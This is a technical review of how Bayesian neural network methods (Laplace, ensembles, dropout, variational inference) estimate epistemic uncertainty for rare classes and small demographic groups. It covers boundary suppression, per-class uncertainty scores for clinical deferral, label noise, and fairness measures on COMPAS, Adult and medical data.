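The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around one trained network, so it inherits that network's mistakes. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) explains why those mistakes tend to fall on the rare class. The paper analyses linear classifiers with many features relative to the number of examples. The last layer of a network on top of fixed features, where practitioners often apply Laplace, is also such a classifier.

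The main simulation has 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a rare class that makes up 15% of the data. With so many features, the classifier can separate the training examples perfectly. On new cases, each class's scores follow a bell curve, part of which lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary. On the training data, fitting the classifier moves the scores that would fall on the wrong side, or just on the right side, up to a fixed margin. More than half of the rare class's training scores ended up at that margin.

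The rare class suffers more because the two classes share what Lyu and colleagues call an overfitting budget. The ratio of features to examples limits the average squared distance that the classifier can push scores, and this average runs over all examples. Pushing most of a class that makes up 15% of the data uses little of the budget, so the classifier with the widest margin places its boundary closer to that class. If m is the average distance of the scores from zero before this shift, β is the shift (a negative number) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the error rates on new cases are

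rare class: Φ(−m − β)

common class: Φ(−m + β)

With m = 1.2 and β = −0.8, for example, the classifier misclassifies 34% of the rare class and 2% of the common class, although it made no errors on the training data. Lyu and colleagues found the same pushed-up training scores in gene-expression data, photographs and film reviews, where the rare class made up 20%, 10% and 2% of examples, respectively. In their simulations, the predicted probabilities also became less accurate as the rare class shrank, even after they moved the boundary to equalise the two error rates.

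These are results about single classifiers, but they show what a Laplace approximation has to work with. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), the approximation changes a trained network's log-odds f to

z = f / √(1 + πv/8)

where v is the variance of the log-odds under the Gaussian. Suppose the trained network gives a patient who has a rare disease log-odds of −3, or a probability of 4.7%. With v = 4 this becomes 13%, and with v = 100 it becomes 38%. It can never pass 50%, because the formula does not change the sign. Kristiadi and colleagues count this as an advantage, since adding the approximation cannot reduce accuracy. For the patients on the wrong side of the boundary, it means that Laplace can lower the network's confidence but cannot correct its decision. That may be enough to send them to a doctor if v is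 large.

The variance v depends on the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. In a yes-or-no problem, a training example with predicted probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the curvature. Suppose a weight affects only one group of 100 people and has a flat prior. If the network gives each person a probability of 0.5, the curvature is 25 and the standard deviation of the weight is 0.2. If the network has memorised their labels and predicts each with probability 0.99, the curvature and the standard deviation are both about 1. At 0.999, the standard deviation is 3.2. The Laplace posterior therefore widens when the network is overconfident on its training examples. This happens to be useful here, but the widening does not reflect the size of the group, which is the same in all three cases.

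When the curvature is close to zero, the posterior's width comes mostly from the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues show that confidence falls as the prior variance rises, and note that people often tune this variance after training. A common method is to maximise the likelihood of validation data, which contain few members of the rare class. How much the tuning softens predictions for that class therefore depends mainly on examples from other classes.

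Laplace still did better than mean-field in the gap experiments. Foong and colleagues tested networks with only 50 units per layer and found that a linearised version of Laplace, which treats the network as a linear function of its weights near the trained solution, was the only method to do well on the random test sets without failing badly in the gaps. When they sampled weights from the same Gaussian without the linear approximation, the predictions fitted the data so badly that the error bars filled the whole plot.

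### Ensembles: when every member makes the same mistake

The networks in an ensemble may all reach the same solution. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, only one boundary has the widest margin, and gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards it from any starting point. An ensemble of last layers trained on the same features would therefore end up agreeing, even on rare-class cases that every member gets wrong. Networks trained from scratch learn different features and usually disagree somewhat, but they still share a data set. If group A makes up 90% of patients, and a symptom predicts disease well in group A but badly in group B, every network can learn to rely on that symptom.

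*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports this kind of agreement in networks that make predictions about connected items. When the mix of inputs changed and errors grew, the ensemble's members still agreed. Averaging their nearly identical predictions improved the log-likelihood by less than 3% over a single network.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes the more general objection that disagreement within an ensemble depends on how it is trained, not on how much the data leave unknown. In one example, the outcome rate in an unseen region is either 10% or 90%, and the available data give no clue which. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. The networks learn to answer 50%, the best single prediction across the two possibilities. With eight networks, the mutual information, which measures their disagreement,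 fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. This result applies to networks that learn the best average answer across many possible problems, whereas most ensembles train on one fixed data set.

Young's other case is closer to ordinary practice, though it uses a linear model with more weights than examples. Gradient descent leaves the weights at their random starting values in any direction that the training data do not cover. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the ensemble's variance for a person with features x is α² times the squared length of the part of x that lies in those directions. The exact Bayesian variance has the same form, with the prior's standard deviation τ in place of α. If α is half of τ, the ensemble's variance is a quarter of the correct value.

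This is a serious problem for anyone who needs the variance itself, but less so for deferral. In this linear case, the ensemble misstates everyone's variance by the same factor, so ranking people by variance still gives the right order, with poorly covered groups more uncertain than well-covered ones. A fixed threshold, however, would defer the wrong number of people. In Young's first case, ranking doesn't work either, because the disagreement disappears altogether.

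### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Smaller data sets should give larger epistemic uncertainty. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested this by training ensembles of ten image-recognition networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Uncertainty fell as they added data above about 1,000 images but rose as they added data below that, so it was too low for the ensembles trained on the fewest images. Those ensembles' uncertainty was also about the same for right and wrong predictions, which would make it useless for choosing cases to defer.

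Fellaji and Pennerath then also varied the size of the network, using simpler networks with two hidden layers. They tested ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout with a rate of 0.5. On handwritten digits, more data lowered the uncertainty as expected, but so did a larger network. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was low for large networks trained on little data, where they had expected it to be highest. They call this the hole. In that region, uncertainty was lower for photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than for new CIFAR-10 images.

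The same group's follow-up, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024), counted how often each method behaved as expected. It used training sets containing 0.5% to 100% of the available images, and networks whose two hidden layers ranged from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024.

| Method | More data lowered uncertainty: digits | More data lowered uncertainty: CIFAR-10 | Larger network raised uncertainty: digits | Larger network raised uncertainty: CIFAR-10 |
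|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 42% | 0% | 15% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 77% | 0% | 12% |
| Evidential network | 92% | 92% | 6% | 6% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100% | 98% | 96% | 100% |

Fellaji and colleagues attribute the rise in mutual information to the approximate posteriors. They prove that, under an exact posterior, new data lower mutual information on average, so the measure itself cannot explain the rise. Their argument that a larger network should be more uncertain is weaker. Its formal version compares a network with an average over many smaller ones, which they concede is hard to interpret when choosing between two particular networks.

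The last row of the table shows their remedy, the conflictual ensemble. Each member trains with a slight bias towards a different class, so the members disagree until the data outweigh these biases. This restored the expected pattern but did not make the uncertainty better at identifying mistakes. On all three image collections in the study, an ordinary ensemble separated right from wrong predictions slightly better. On photographs of house numbers, a wrong prediction had higher uncertainty than a correct one 83% of the time with the ordinary ensemble and 78% with the conflictual one.

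Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation for the effect of network size. If 24 networks are split into two ensembles of 12, the averages of the two ensembles differ much less than the individual networks do, because averaging removes most of the disagreement. Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over many parts of itself in a similar way. Kirsch reproduced the effect on handwritten digits, then extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one and recovered much of the missing disagreement, but notes that this does not prove the explanation. Wider networks were also slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, even though their uncertainty had shrunk, so uncertainty estimates that are low overall can still rank inputs well.

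More recent work suggests that scale doesn't always make matters worse. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a visible part, which appears as disagreement among ensemble members, and an invisible part, which the ensemble misses. It finds that the visible share grows with scale in language models. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) argues that sampling from the posterior should still have an advantage over ensembles when there is little data.

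None of these experiments measured a small group inside a large data set. Fellaji and Pennerath shrank the whole training set, so their networks had little data to learn any features from. A network trained on 9,000 patients from group A and 100 from group B can learn useful features from A. Those features may help with B, or they may lead every member of the ensemble to make the same mistake.

### Treating similar people alike

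The choice of approximation can also affect the predictions themselves. Individual fairness requires a model to give similar predictions to similar people. Doherty, Wicker and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested for individual fairness on the Adult income data and on Folktables, a newer collection, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They used two definitions of similarity and networks of many sizes, and searched for the pairs of similar people whose predictions differed most.

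Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave smaller differences than an ordinary network in nearly every comparison. Variational inference usually did too, but on the Adult data it had no general advantage under one of the two definitions. Averaging 50 posterior samples instead of one halved the difference for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Averaging the members of a deep ensemble barely changed it, and even a single sample from either Bayesian method was fairer than the ensemble.

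Doherty and colleagues think Bayesian training and averaging make predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input. A model can have this property and still misstate its uncertainty about a small group. The single-rate model of drug response was perfectly fair by this measure but wrong about 70% of group B.

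## How the choice of uncertainty score affects rare classes and small groups

Even a good posterior gives a set of sampled predictions for each person, which we have to reduce to one number to rank people for deferral. The usual scores treat probabilities near 0 or 1 differently from probabilities near 0.5. This matters for rare diseases and for groups in which few people have the outcome, because most of the predicted probabilities in these cases are near 0.

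### Boundary suppression

Suppose the sampled networks give a patient various probabilities p of having a disease, with mean μ. Each p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never larger than p. Therefore

Var[p] = (average of p²) − μ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

As the mean of the networks' predicted probabilities approaches 0 or 1, their maximum possible variance shrinks toward 0, however much the networks disagree. The variance can be as large as 0.25 at a mean of 0.5, but it can't exceed 0.0099 at a mean of 0.01. Toure and Stephens call this boundary suppression.

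In practice the variance shrinks much faster than this bound requires. A classifier first computes log-odds and then converts them to a probability, and the conversion squeezes differences near 0 and 1. Here are two patients for whom two sampled networks differ by 2 in log-odds:

| Log-odds | Probabilities | Mean | Variance | Largest possible variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.269 and 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.25 |
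| −5 and −3 | 0.007 and 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.0004 | 0.026 |

The networks disagree equally about both patients on the log-odds scale, but the variance is about 129 times smaller for the second patient, while the bound is only 9.5 times smaller. When the probability is near zero, a given change in log-odds changes it by an amount roughly proportional to the probability itself, so the variance falls roughly in proportion to the square of μ.

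Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, interpret the variance as the expected reduction in squared error from learning the true probability. By that standard, the difference between 0.7% and 4.7% hardly matters. But suppose that missing the disease is 50 times as bad as treating a healthy person. A doctor should then treat anyone whose probability is above about 2%. Both networks put the first patient above that threshold, but only one puts the second patient above it. The second patient should therefore be deferred, but ranking by variance would defer the first instead.

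Boundary suppression can also hide the size of a group. Suppose each group has its own disease rate with a uniform prior, as in the earlier drug example. In one group, 180 of 900 patients have the disease, and in the other, 1 of 100 does.

| | 180 of 900 | 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.201 | 0.020 |
| Standard deviation of the rate | 0.0133 | 0.0137 |
| Standard deviation of the log-odds | 0.08 | 0.81 |
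| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0006 | 0.0045 |

The small group has a ninth of the data but almost the same standard deviation as the large group. Its rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, a more than twentyfold range, while the large group's rate is almost certainly between 17% and 23%. These posteriors are exact, so better inference wouldn't help. Comparing average variance between groups, for example on COMPAS or Adult, therefore partly compares their base rates.

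### A score for each class

Mutual information separates these two groups correctly. To show which class the networks disagree about, Toure and Stephens split it into one part per class, using a Taylor expansion of the entropy H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ around the mean prediction. The second derivative with respect to pₖ is −1/pₖ, and no second-order term mixes two classes. When we average over the samples, the first-order terms cancel, which leaves

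average of H(p) ≈ H(μ) − ½ Σ Var[pₖ]/μₖ

Mutual information is H(μ) minus this average, so it is approximately the sum over classes of

Cₖ = Var[pₖ] / (2μₖ)

For the patient with sampled probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the scores for the two classes add up to 0.12 nats, close to the exact mutual information of 0.128.

In the log-odds example, the disease score is 0.053 for the first patient and 0.0077 for the second, so the gap falls from 129-fold to about 7-fold. Some gap remains because the variance contains roughly two factors of μ and the score divides by only one. Mutual information differs only about 13-fold between these patients, so it already includes much of the correction. In the two-group example, the disease score is about 11 times as high for the small group as for the large one. The disease and healthy scores sum to 1/(2(n + 3)), which depends on the number of patients n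 but not on the disease rate.

Researchers disagree about whether an uncertainty score should depend on the mean of the sampled probabilities. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that adding the same amount to every sampled probability should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Mutual information does change, from 0.027 nats when the probabilities are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 to 0.030 nats when they are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. The variance doesn't change, which is one reason Sale and colleagues prefer it. Toure and Stephens deliberately give up this property, because a score that doesn't depend on the mean can't correct for a small mean. Their argument is the stronger one for rare classes, because a spread of two percentage points is small compared with a probability of 50% but as large as a probability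 of 2%.

### When the approximation fails

The Taylor expansion is accurate when the samples lie close to their mean, but not when a few lie far above it. If 29 sampled networks give a patient a 1% chance of disease and one gives 50%, the expansion gives the disease class a score of 0.147, but the exact contribution of that class to mutual information is 0.040.

Toure and Stephens detect such cases by comparing the next term of the expansion with the score itself. If m₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, the ratio is

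|m₃| / (3μₖ Var[pₖ])

They treat the score as reliable when this ratio is below 0.3, which they call a practical tolerance. In the example the ratio is 5.8. The check measures only skewness, so it can miss errors when the samples are symmetric. For the second patient in the log-odds example, the ratio is zero, but the score is 11% below the exact contribution.

The check also qualifies one of the paper's arguments. As μ approaches zero, so does the largest possible variance, but the largest possible Cₖ approaches ½. Cₖ reaches its maximum only if every network is certain and some contradict the others. If one network in 100 is certain of disease and the rest are certain of health, the two classes' scores add up to 0.5, while the exact mutual information is 0.056. So a rare class gets its highest scores in cases where the score is a poor guide to mutual information. This may be tolerable for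 deferral, since the error sends more cases to a doctor.

To test the effect of rarity, Toure and Stephens cut one of four classes of clothing photographs to 10% of its training examples. The share of reliable scores fell only from 99% to 94%. But the average probability for that class was still 0.73 at the end, far from the boundary near zero where the approximation is weakest.

Having many classes causes a different problem. Each class's score is divided by its average probability, which is low when there are many classes, and this inflates the total. With 100 classes of photographs, the sum of the scores exceeded mutual information by 17% for a variational network and by 89% for Monte Carlo dropout. Toure and Stephens suggest adding up the scores of only the most probable classes, or reporting mutual information as well.

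### Deferring photographs of the retina

Toure and Stephens tested the score mainly on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. They pooled 39,970 photographs from three public collections. About 70% showed no disease, 7% mild, 16% moderate and 6% severe disease. They called moderate and severe disease critical because those patients need treatment. They trained an image network by variational inference and drew 30 posterior samples for each of 7,948 test photographs.

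Toure and Stephens deferred the photographs with the highest scores. They measured risk as the share of the remaining critical photographs that the model classified as safe, and averaged this share over all levels of coverage to get the selective risk. They later repeated the test with Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of five networks.

| Score used for deferral | Variational | Dropout | Ensemble |
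|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Cₖ of the two critical classes | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 |
| Safe–critical confusion score | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.354 |
| Variance, all classes | 0.457 | 0.364 | – |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.604 | 0.249 | – |
| Variance, critical classes only | 0.650 | 0.463 | 0.447 |

With the variational network, the larger Cₖ gave a selective risk 34.7% lower than mutual information did and 56.2% lower than the summed variance of the critical classes did. Entropy also did badly, as did deferring the photographs with the lowest top probability (0.639). The network gave severe disease an average probability of only about 0.06, which limited how large the variance for that class could be.

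The 56.2% figure comes from a comparison with a weak baseline, a version of variance that Toure and Stephens constructed to cover only the critical classes. Sale and colleagues' original global score adds the variances of all classes, and its risk was 0.457, close to that of mutual information. Restricting variance to the rare classes made it perform worse, as expected from boundary suppression.

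Dividing by the mean may not explain the whole gain either. In a footnote, Toure and Stephens report that exact mutual information, computed only on whether a photograph is safe or critical, had a risk of 0.284, effectively tied with the larger Cₖ. They left it out of the main comparison because it is not one of their per-class scores and because its calculation sometimes broke down at probabilities near 0 or 1. For deferral, measuring uncertainty about the clinically relevant question may therefore matter as much as correcting for rare classes.

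The advantage also looks smaller when measured by the number of missed cases. At 80% coverage, the model misclassified 30.2% of the critical photographs it kept when it used the larger Cₖ, and 33.9% when it used mutual information. But it kept 1,293 critical photographs with the larger Cₖ and 1,183 with mutual information, which implies about 390 and 400 missed cases, respectively. At this coverage, the new score mainly let the model keep more critical cases that it classified correctly.

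Changing the posterior reversed the ranking. With dropout, entropy gave a much lower risk than the larger Cₖ, and with the ensemble, plain mutual information also did better than the larger Cₖ. In both cases, the best policy used the safe–critical confusion score. For each pair of one safe and one critical class, this score multiplies the geometric mean of their Cₖ scores by the strength of the negative correlation between their sampled probabilities. It is high when probability shifts between safe and critical grades from one sampled network to another.

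Toure and Stephens blame skewness for the result with dropout, where only 22% of photographs had a reliable score for severe disease, compared with 63% for the variational network. Skewness can't be the whole explanation, because the figure for the ensemble was 85% and the larger Cₖ still performed worse than mutual information. Their broader conclusion, that the quality of the posterior matters at least as much as the score, fits all three results. A hospital would need to test each combination of posterior and score on its own patients. The experiment compared grades of disease, not demographic groups, so it doesn't show whether the score would make deferral fairer.

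An uncertainty score for the critical class alone can miss unfamiliar patients. In another experiment, Toure and Stephens trained a network to predict deaths among adults in intensive care and then gave it records of newborns. Uncertainty about survival roughly doubled, while uncertainty about death rose by 30%. The score for death alone was therefore worse at identifying newborns than the two scores combined. A hospital might face the same problem with a group that is missing from its training data.

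### Noisy labels and epistemic scores

Deferral by epistemic uncertainty assumes that the score measures missing knowledge, not noise in the outcome. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) call estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty orthogonal if a change in one kind of uncertainty doesn't affect the estimate of the other. They tested this by shuffling between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which adds noise without changing the inputs. They then measured how strongly the epistemic score correlated with the resulting rise in errors. Ideally, the correlation would be zero.

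For deep ensembles scored by mutual information, the correlation was 0.31 on CIFAR-10, 0.56 on clothing photographs, 0.70 on a small data set about wine and 0.93 on recordings of brain activity. An alternative, in which the network predicts the variance of its own log-odds, had a correlation of at least 0.97 on every data set. On ImageNet, mutual information had a correlation of 0.015, compared with 0.64 for a score based on variance. That comparison used a single run with four levels of noise, so the exact figures are uncertain.

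The model with one rate per group may explain why variance follows noise more closely than mutual information does. Suppose 5% of a group of 100 people have a disease, but the records give the wrong diagnosis for a random fifth of the group. The recorded rate is then 23%, and with a uniform prior the posterior variance is 3.25 times what it would be with correct records. Mutual information stays at roughly 1/(2(n + 3)), because n, the number of people in the group, is the same.

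Some of this leakage is correct, however. In the earlier blood-pressure example, doubling the standard deviation of the noise would double the posterior standard deviation for group B from 0.100 to 0.200, since noisier measurements provide less information. De Jong and colleagues expect epistemic uncertainty to stay roughly constant as noise rises, while Wimmer and colleagues expected it to rise somewhat. Exact inference supports Wimmer and colleagues' view for the variance of a group's mean. A correlation also doesn't show how large the leakage is, since even a tiny increase in epistemic uncertainty can correlate perfectly with the noise.

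Toure and Stephens measured this leakage by dividing the percentage rise in the epistemic score by that in the aleatoric score. When they trained the whole network by variational inference, the ratio stayed below 0.05 for both mutual information and the sum of the Cₖ scores. When they put a Bayesian last layer on a frozen, pretrained network, it was between 0.74 and 1.97. De Jong and colleagues also found more leakage after pretraining. Their correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.31 for an ensemble trained from scratch and 0.985 for one whose members started from the same pretrained weights. Many practical classifiers build on pretrained networks, so their epistemic scores may partly measure label noise.

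Missing knowledge can also appear as noise. Before a group has any data, a uniform prior on its rate gives a mutual information of 0.19 nats out of a total uncertainty of 0.69, so 72% of it counts as aleatoric. Someone relying on this split could conclude that collecting data on the group would do little good. Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. It reaches its maximum only when half of the sampled networks are certain of one outcome and half of the other.

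For a group with noisier labels, these errors can raise or lower the deferral rate. If noise raises the epistemic score, the model defers more of the group's cases. A doctor may be unable to help if the outcome is unpredictable or the photograph is too blurred to read. But if the noise comes from poor record-keeping, a doctor who examines the patient may do much better than the model. A policy that defers only on epistemic uncertainty could fail to refer these patients to a doctor when the network correctly classes the noise as aleatoric.

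Heavy noise in the data can hide a model's lack of knowledge. For a yes-or-no outcome, total entropy can't exceed 0.693 nats, so if the aleatoric part, which measures noise, is 0.65, the epistemic part can be at most 0.043. De Jong and colleagues show this with artificial data in which two classes overlap more towards the right. A dropout network's epistemic uncertainty was high beyond the left edge of the data but not beyond the right edge, although the network had no examples in either region.

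All of these experiments spread the label noise at random, but errors in medical records may be mostly in one direction. Suppose 10% of a group have a disease, but doctors have missed 40% of those cases. The network learns a rate of 6%, and the posterior variance is about 37% lower than it would be with correct labels. The group then appears healthier than it is, and the predictions for it appear more certain than they should. No score computed from the network's predictions can reveal the missing diagnoses, so someone has to check the labels.

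## Measured uncertainty across groups and classes of unequal size

Trained networks are often less certain about classes they have rarely seen. There is less evidence about small demographic groups, with some results showing higher uncertainty and others lower. Some published gaps in uncertainty between groups also seem to come from how close the predictions are to 0 or 1, which has little to do with how much data each group supplied.

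### Evidence that rarity raises uncertainty

In *Striking the Right Balance with Uncertainty*, Khan, Hayat and colleagues (2019) removed 90% of the images from five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, leaving about 500 training images in each, compared with 5,000 in each of the other classes. They extracted features with a network pretrained on ImageNet, then trained a small dropout network on those features. The variance over ten dropout passes was higher for the depleted classes.

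They describe uncertainty as inversely proportional to class frequency, but an experiment with two class sizes can't show that the relationship is proportional. The result also seems to conflict with the earlier formula for dropout variance, which does not contain the number of examples. Boundary suppression, the shrinking of a probability's variance near 0 and 1, could reconcile the two. A classifier makes less confident predictions about a rare class, so the same dropout noise produces a wider spread of probabilities. If so, rarity affects dropout's uncertainty estimate only through the prediction itself, and an ordinary network's confidence might have shown the same difference between the classes.

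Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, used the Folktables census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and split people into four subgroups by sex and income. High-earning women were the smallest subgroup. The researchers measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of each person's prediction over 1,000 passes, once with dropout and once with a Bayesian neural network. Under both methods, high-earning women had the largest share of very uncertain predictions, and this share was smaller for subgroups that made up more of the training data.

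They also found instability without using a Bayesian method. After 100 passes through the training data, the network's accuracy had settled, but some people's predicted class kept changing as training continued. The share of high-earning women whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice that of any other subgroup.

This is good evidence that the network was less sure about the people in its smallest subgroup. It is weaker evidence about women in general, because the subgroup is defined by outcome as well as sex. A high-earning woman may resemble many women who earn less, so the network would give her an intermediate probability. Boundary suppression affects such probabilities less than the near-zero probabilities of many low earners. Ganesh and colleagues did not vary the subgroup's size alone, so their result can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

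### Uncertainty as a measure of fairness

Kuzucu and colleagues propose calling a model fair if its average uncertainty is the same for every group. Their measure is a ratio:

F = average uncertainty for the minority group / average uncertainty for the majority group

They treated a ratio more than 0.2 away from 1 as unfair, and computed the ratio separately for epistemic, aleatoric and total uncertainty using the variance formulas. For COMPAS and Adult, they trained Bayesian networks by Bayes by Backprop, the variational method of Blundell and colleagues, and drew 10 samples per prediction. The COMPAS network had one hidden layer of 100 units, and the Adult network had none.

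One objection is that a small group should often get more uncertainty. Kuzucu and colleagues partly accept this, since they warn that forcing the estimates to match would not change the real uncertainties. The ratio is therefore more useful as a diagnostic than as a target.

However, higher epistemic uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean that a group has too few people in the data. In one of the paper's artificial data sets, two groups were equally large and the network was 95% accurate on both, but one group's features were much more spread out. That group's epistemic uncertainty was 0.0011, against 0.0004 for the other. The ratio is 2.75, as the paper's table shows, but its text mistakenly gives 275.

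### COMPAS: more uncertainty about the larger groups

On COMPAS, the network was less certain about men than about women, although the data contain more than four times as many men. It was also less certain about Black defendants than about white defendants, who are fewer in the data.

| Group | People | Reoffended | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,175 | 52% | 0.0006 | 0.230 | 30% |
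| White | 2,103 | 39% | 0.0004 | 0.158 | 32% |
| Women | 1,175 | 35% | 0.0003 | 0.160 | 23% |
| Men | 4,997 | 48% | 0.0006 | 0.205 | 32% |
| Under 25 | 1,347 | – | 0.0010 | 0.346 | 36% |
| Over 45 | 1,293 | – | 0.0002 | 0.103 | 25% |

The ratios of epistemic uncertainty, calculated from unrounded values, are 1.55 for Black to white defendants, 0.50 for women to men and 4.35 for under-25s to over-45s. The last comparison is the most informative because the two groups are almost the same size.

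Kuzucu and colleagues attribute the higher uncertainty for Black defendants and men to class imbalance within those groups, which they say more data could fix. This explanation is inconsistent with their own counts, in which Black defendants and men are split almost evenly between those who reoffended and those who did not, while white defendants and women are less balanced. Kuzucu and colleagues also suggest that biased or mistyped records raise the uncertainty for some groups. This is possible, but testing it would require cleaner labels.

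Boundary suppression explains more of the pattern. It acts on individual predictions, which vary much more than the groups' average reoffending rates, and the aleatoric column shows roughly how far those predictions lie from 0 and 1. The average rates are too similar to produce the pattern. If everyone had their group's average rate, and the sampled networks disagreed equally in log-odds about everyone, the ratio would be about 1.10 for race and 0.83 for sex.

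That column is the average of p(1 − p), apparently summed over both outcomes, since some values exceed 0.25. With equal disagreement in log-odds, the variance of a probability is roughly proportional to the square of p(1 − p). The epistemic ratio should then be the square of the aleatoric ratio if everyone within a group has the same prediction, and equal to it if the groups differ only in how many people have predictions near 0.5, with everyone else's close to 0 or 1.

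| Comparison | Aleatoric ratio | Its square | Reported epistemic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black to white | 1.46 | 2.13 | 1.55 |
| Under 25 to over 45 | 3.36 | 11.3 | 4.35 |
| Women to men | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

For race and age, the reported ratio falls between the two cases, so the networks need not have disagreed more in log-odds about Black or young defendants. For women, it falls slightly below both, so boundary suppression probably accounts for only part of the gap. The mean-field approximation might contribute to the rest, since it can understate uncertainty for the smaller group, depending on how the groups are coded. These inferences are based on published averages, and only the individual predictions could confirm them.

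If a network's probabilities are calibrated, its error rate on a yes-or-no question can't exceed its total uncertainty, which on this scale is the average of 2p̄(1 − p̄) over people. The network was less uncertain about white defendants than about Black defendants (0.158 against 0.231), but it was wrong about white defendants slightly more often (32% against 30%). It was therefore overconfident about both groups, and more so about white defendants. It missed 66% of the white defendants who went on to reoffend, against 25% of the Black ones.

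When Kuzucu and colleagues varied the number of hidden units, the groups' uncertainty levels changed but their ordering stayed the same. The ordering is therefore less likely to be an accident of network size, but a wider network trained by the same method could have the same bias.

### Adult and D-Vlog

On the Adult income data, the smaller groups had far higher epistemic uncertainty. It was reported as 151 times higher for Black people than for white people (2,817 and 25,933 people) and 521 times higher for women than for men (9,872 and 20,380). We would expect this direction from the group sizes. Boundary suppression can't explain it, because the smaller groups' predictions were closer to zero, which should have lowered their variance. Only 13% of Black people and 11% of women in the data earn more than $50,000, against 26% of white people and 31% of men.

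But the ratios are implausibly large. If each group had its own income rate, exact Bayesian inference would give that rate a variance about 5 times as high for Black people as for white people, and about the same for women and men. The ratio is also larger for sex than for race, even though the data is much less imbalanced by sex.

There are several problems with the reported figures as well:

- The total uncertainty is between 0.0003 and 0.0008 for the four groups, but its aleatoric part alone is 0.01. A total can't be smaller than one of its parts.
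- The table gives epistemic values of 0.0001 for women and 0.00000006 for men. Even allowing for rounding, their ratio would be at least 769, not 521.
- The text describes the epistemic gap as being against men, while the table gives women the higher value.

If the aleatoric value is right, the network was almost certain about nearly everyone. A calibrated network that certain would err on about 1% of people, but this one erred on 13% of women and 27% of men. A few people can also dominate the average variance when most predictions are this extreme. If nine sampled networks give one man a probability of 0 and the tenth gives him 1, his variance is 0.09. He alone would add 0.000009 to the average over 10,000 men, which is 150 times the value reported for all men. A ratio of 521 could therefore depend on a handful of people. The Adult results may support the view that smaller groups get more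 uncertainty, but they can't be used to estimate how much more.

D-Vlog is a dataset for detecting depression, made up of features from 639 YouTube videos of women and 322 of men. Kuzucu and colleagues found Bayesian networks hard to train on it and used ensembles of five networks instead.

| Input | Epistemic, women | Epistemic, men | Ratio | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
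| Audio and video | 0.006 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 59% | 73% |
| Audio only | 0.022 | 0.016 | 1.38 | 63% | 75% |
| Video only | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.96 | 63% | 66% |

Women supplied twice as many videos, but the ensembles were never clearly more certain about women than about men, and with audio alone they were less certain. Kuzucu and colleagues attribute this to the data set's limit of 596 seconds per video. Videos of depressed women averaged 667 seconds and lost their endings, while the other three combinations of sex and diagnosis were shorter on average. This is a reasonable explanation for the audio result, and retraining the model on clips of equal length could test it. It works less well for the combined model, which was 14 percentage points less accurate for women but had equal uncertainty of both kinds for the two sexes, so users could not have detected the accuracy gap from the uncertainty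 scores.

### Depleting one class on purpose

A controlled experiment can avoid many of these difficulties by changing a class's share of the training data and testing on the same examples before and after. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, ran such experiments on a mean-field Bayesian network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten networks. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds, which changed both the data split and the training.

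One task was to identify four types of bone marrow cell from their gene expression. Saran and colleagues cut the training cells of one type, erythroblasts (which develop into red blood cells), from 2,673 to 587, while the counts for the other three types rose. All three methods stayed between 95% and 99% accurate. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability.

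For cells that the network identified as erythroblasts, the Bayesian network's median score rose by 5.6 units on a base-2 logarithmic scale, or almost 50-fold, and it rose in all five seeds. The ensemble's median score rose by 1.2 units, or slightly more than twofold. Dropout's did not change on average and rose in only two seeds. The Bayesian network therefore distinguished the depleted class most clearly.

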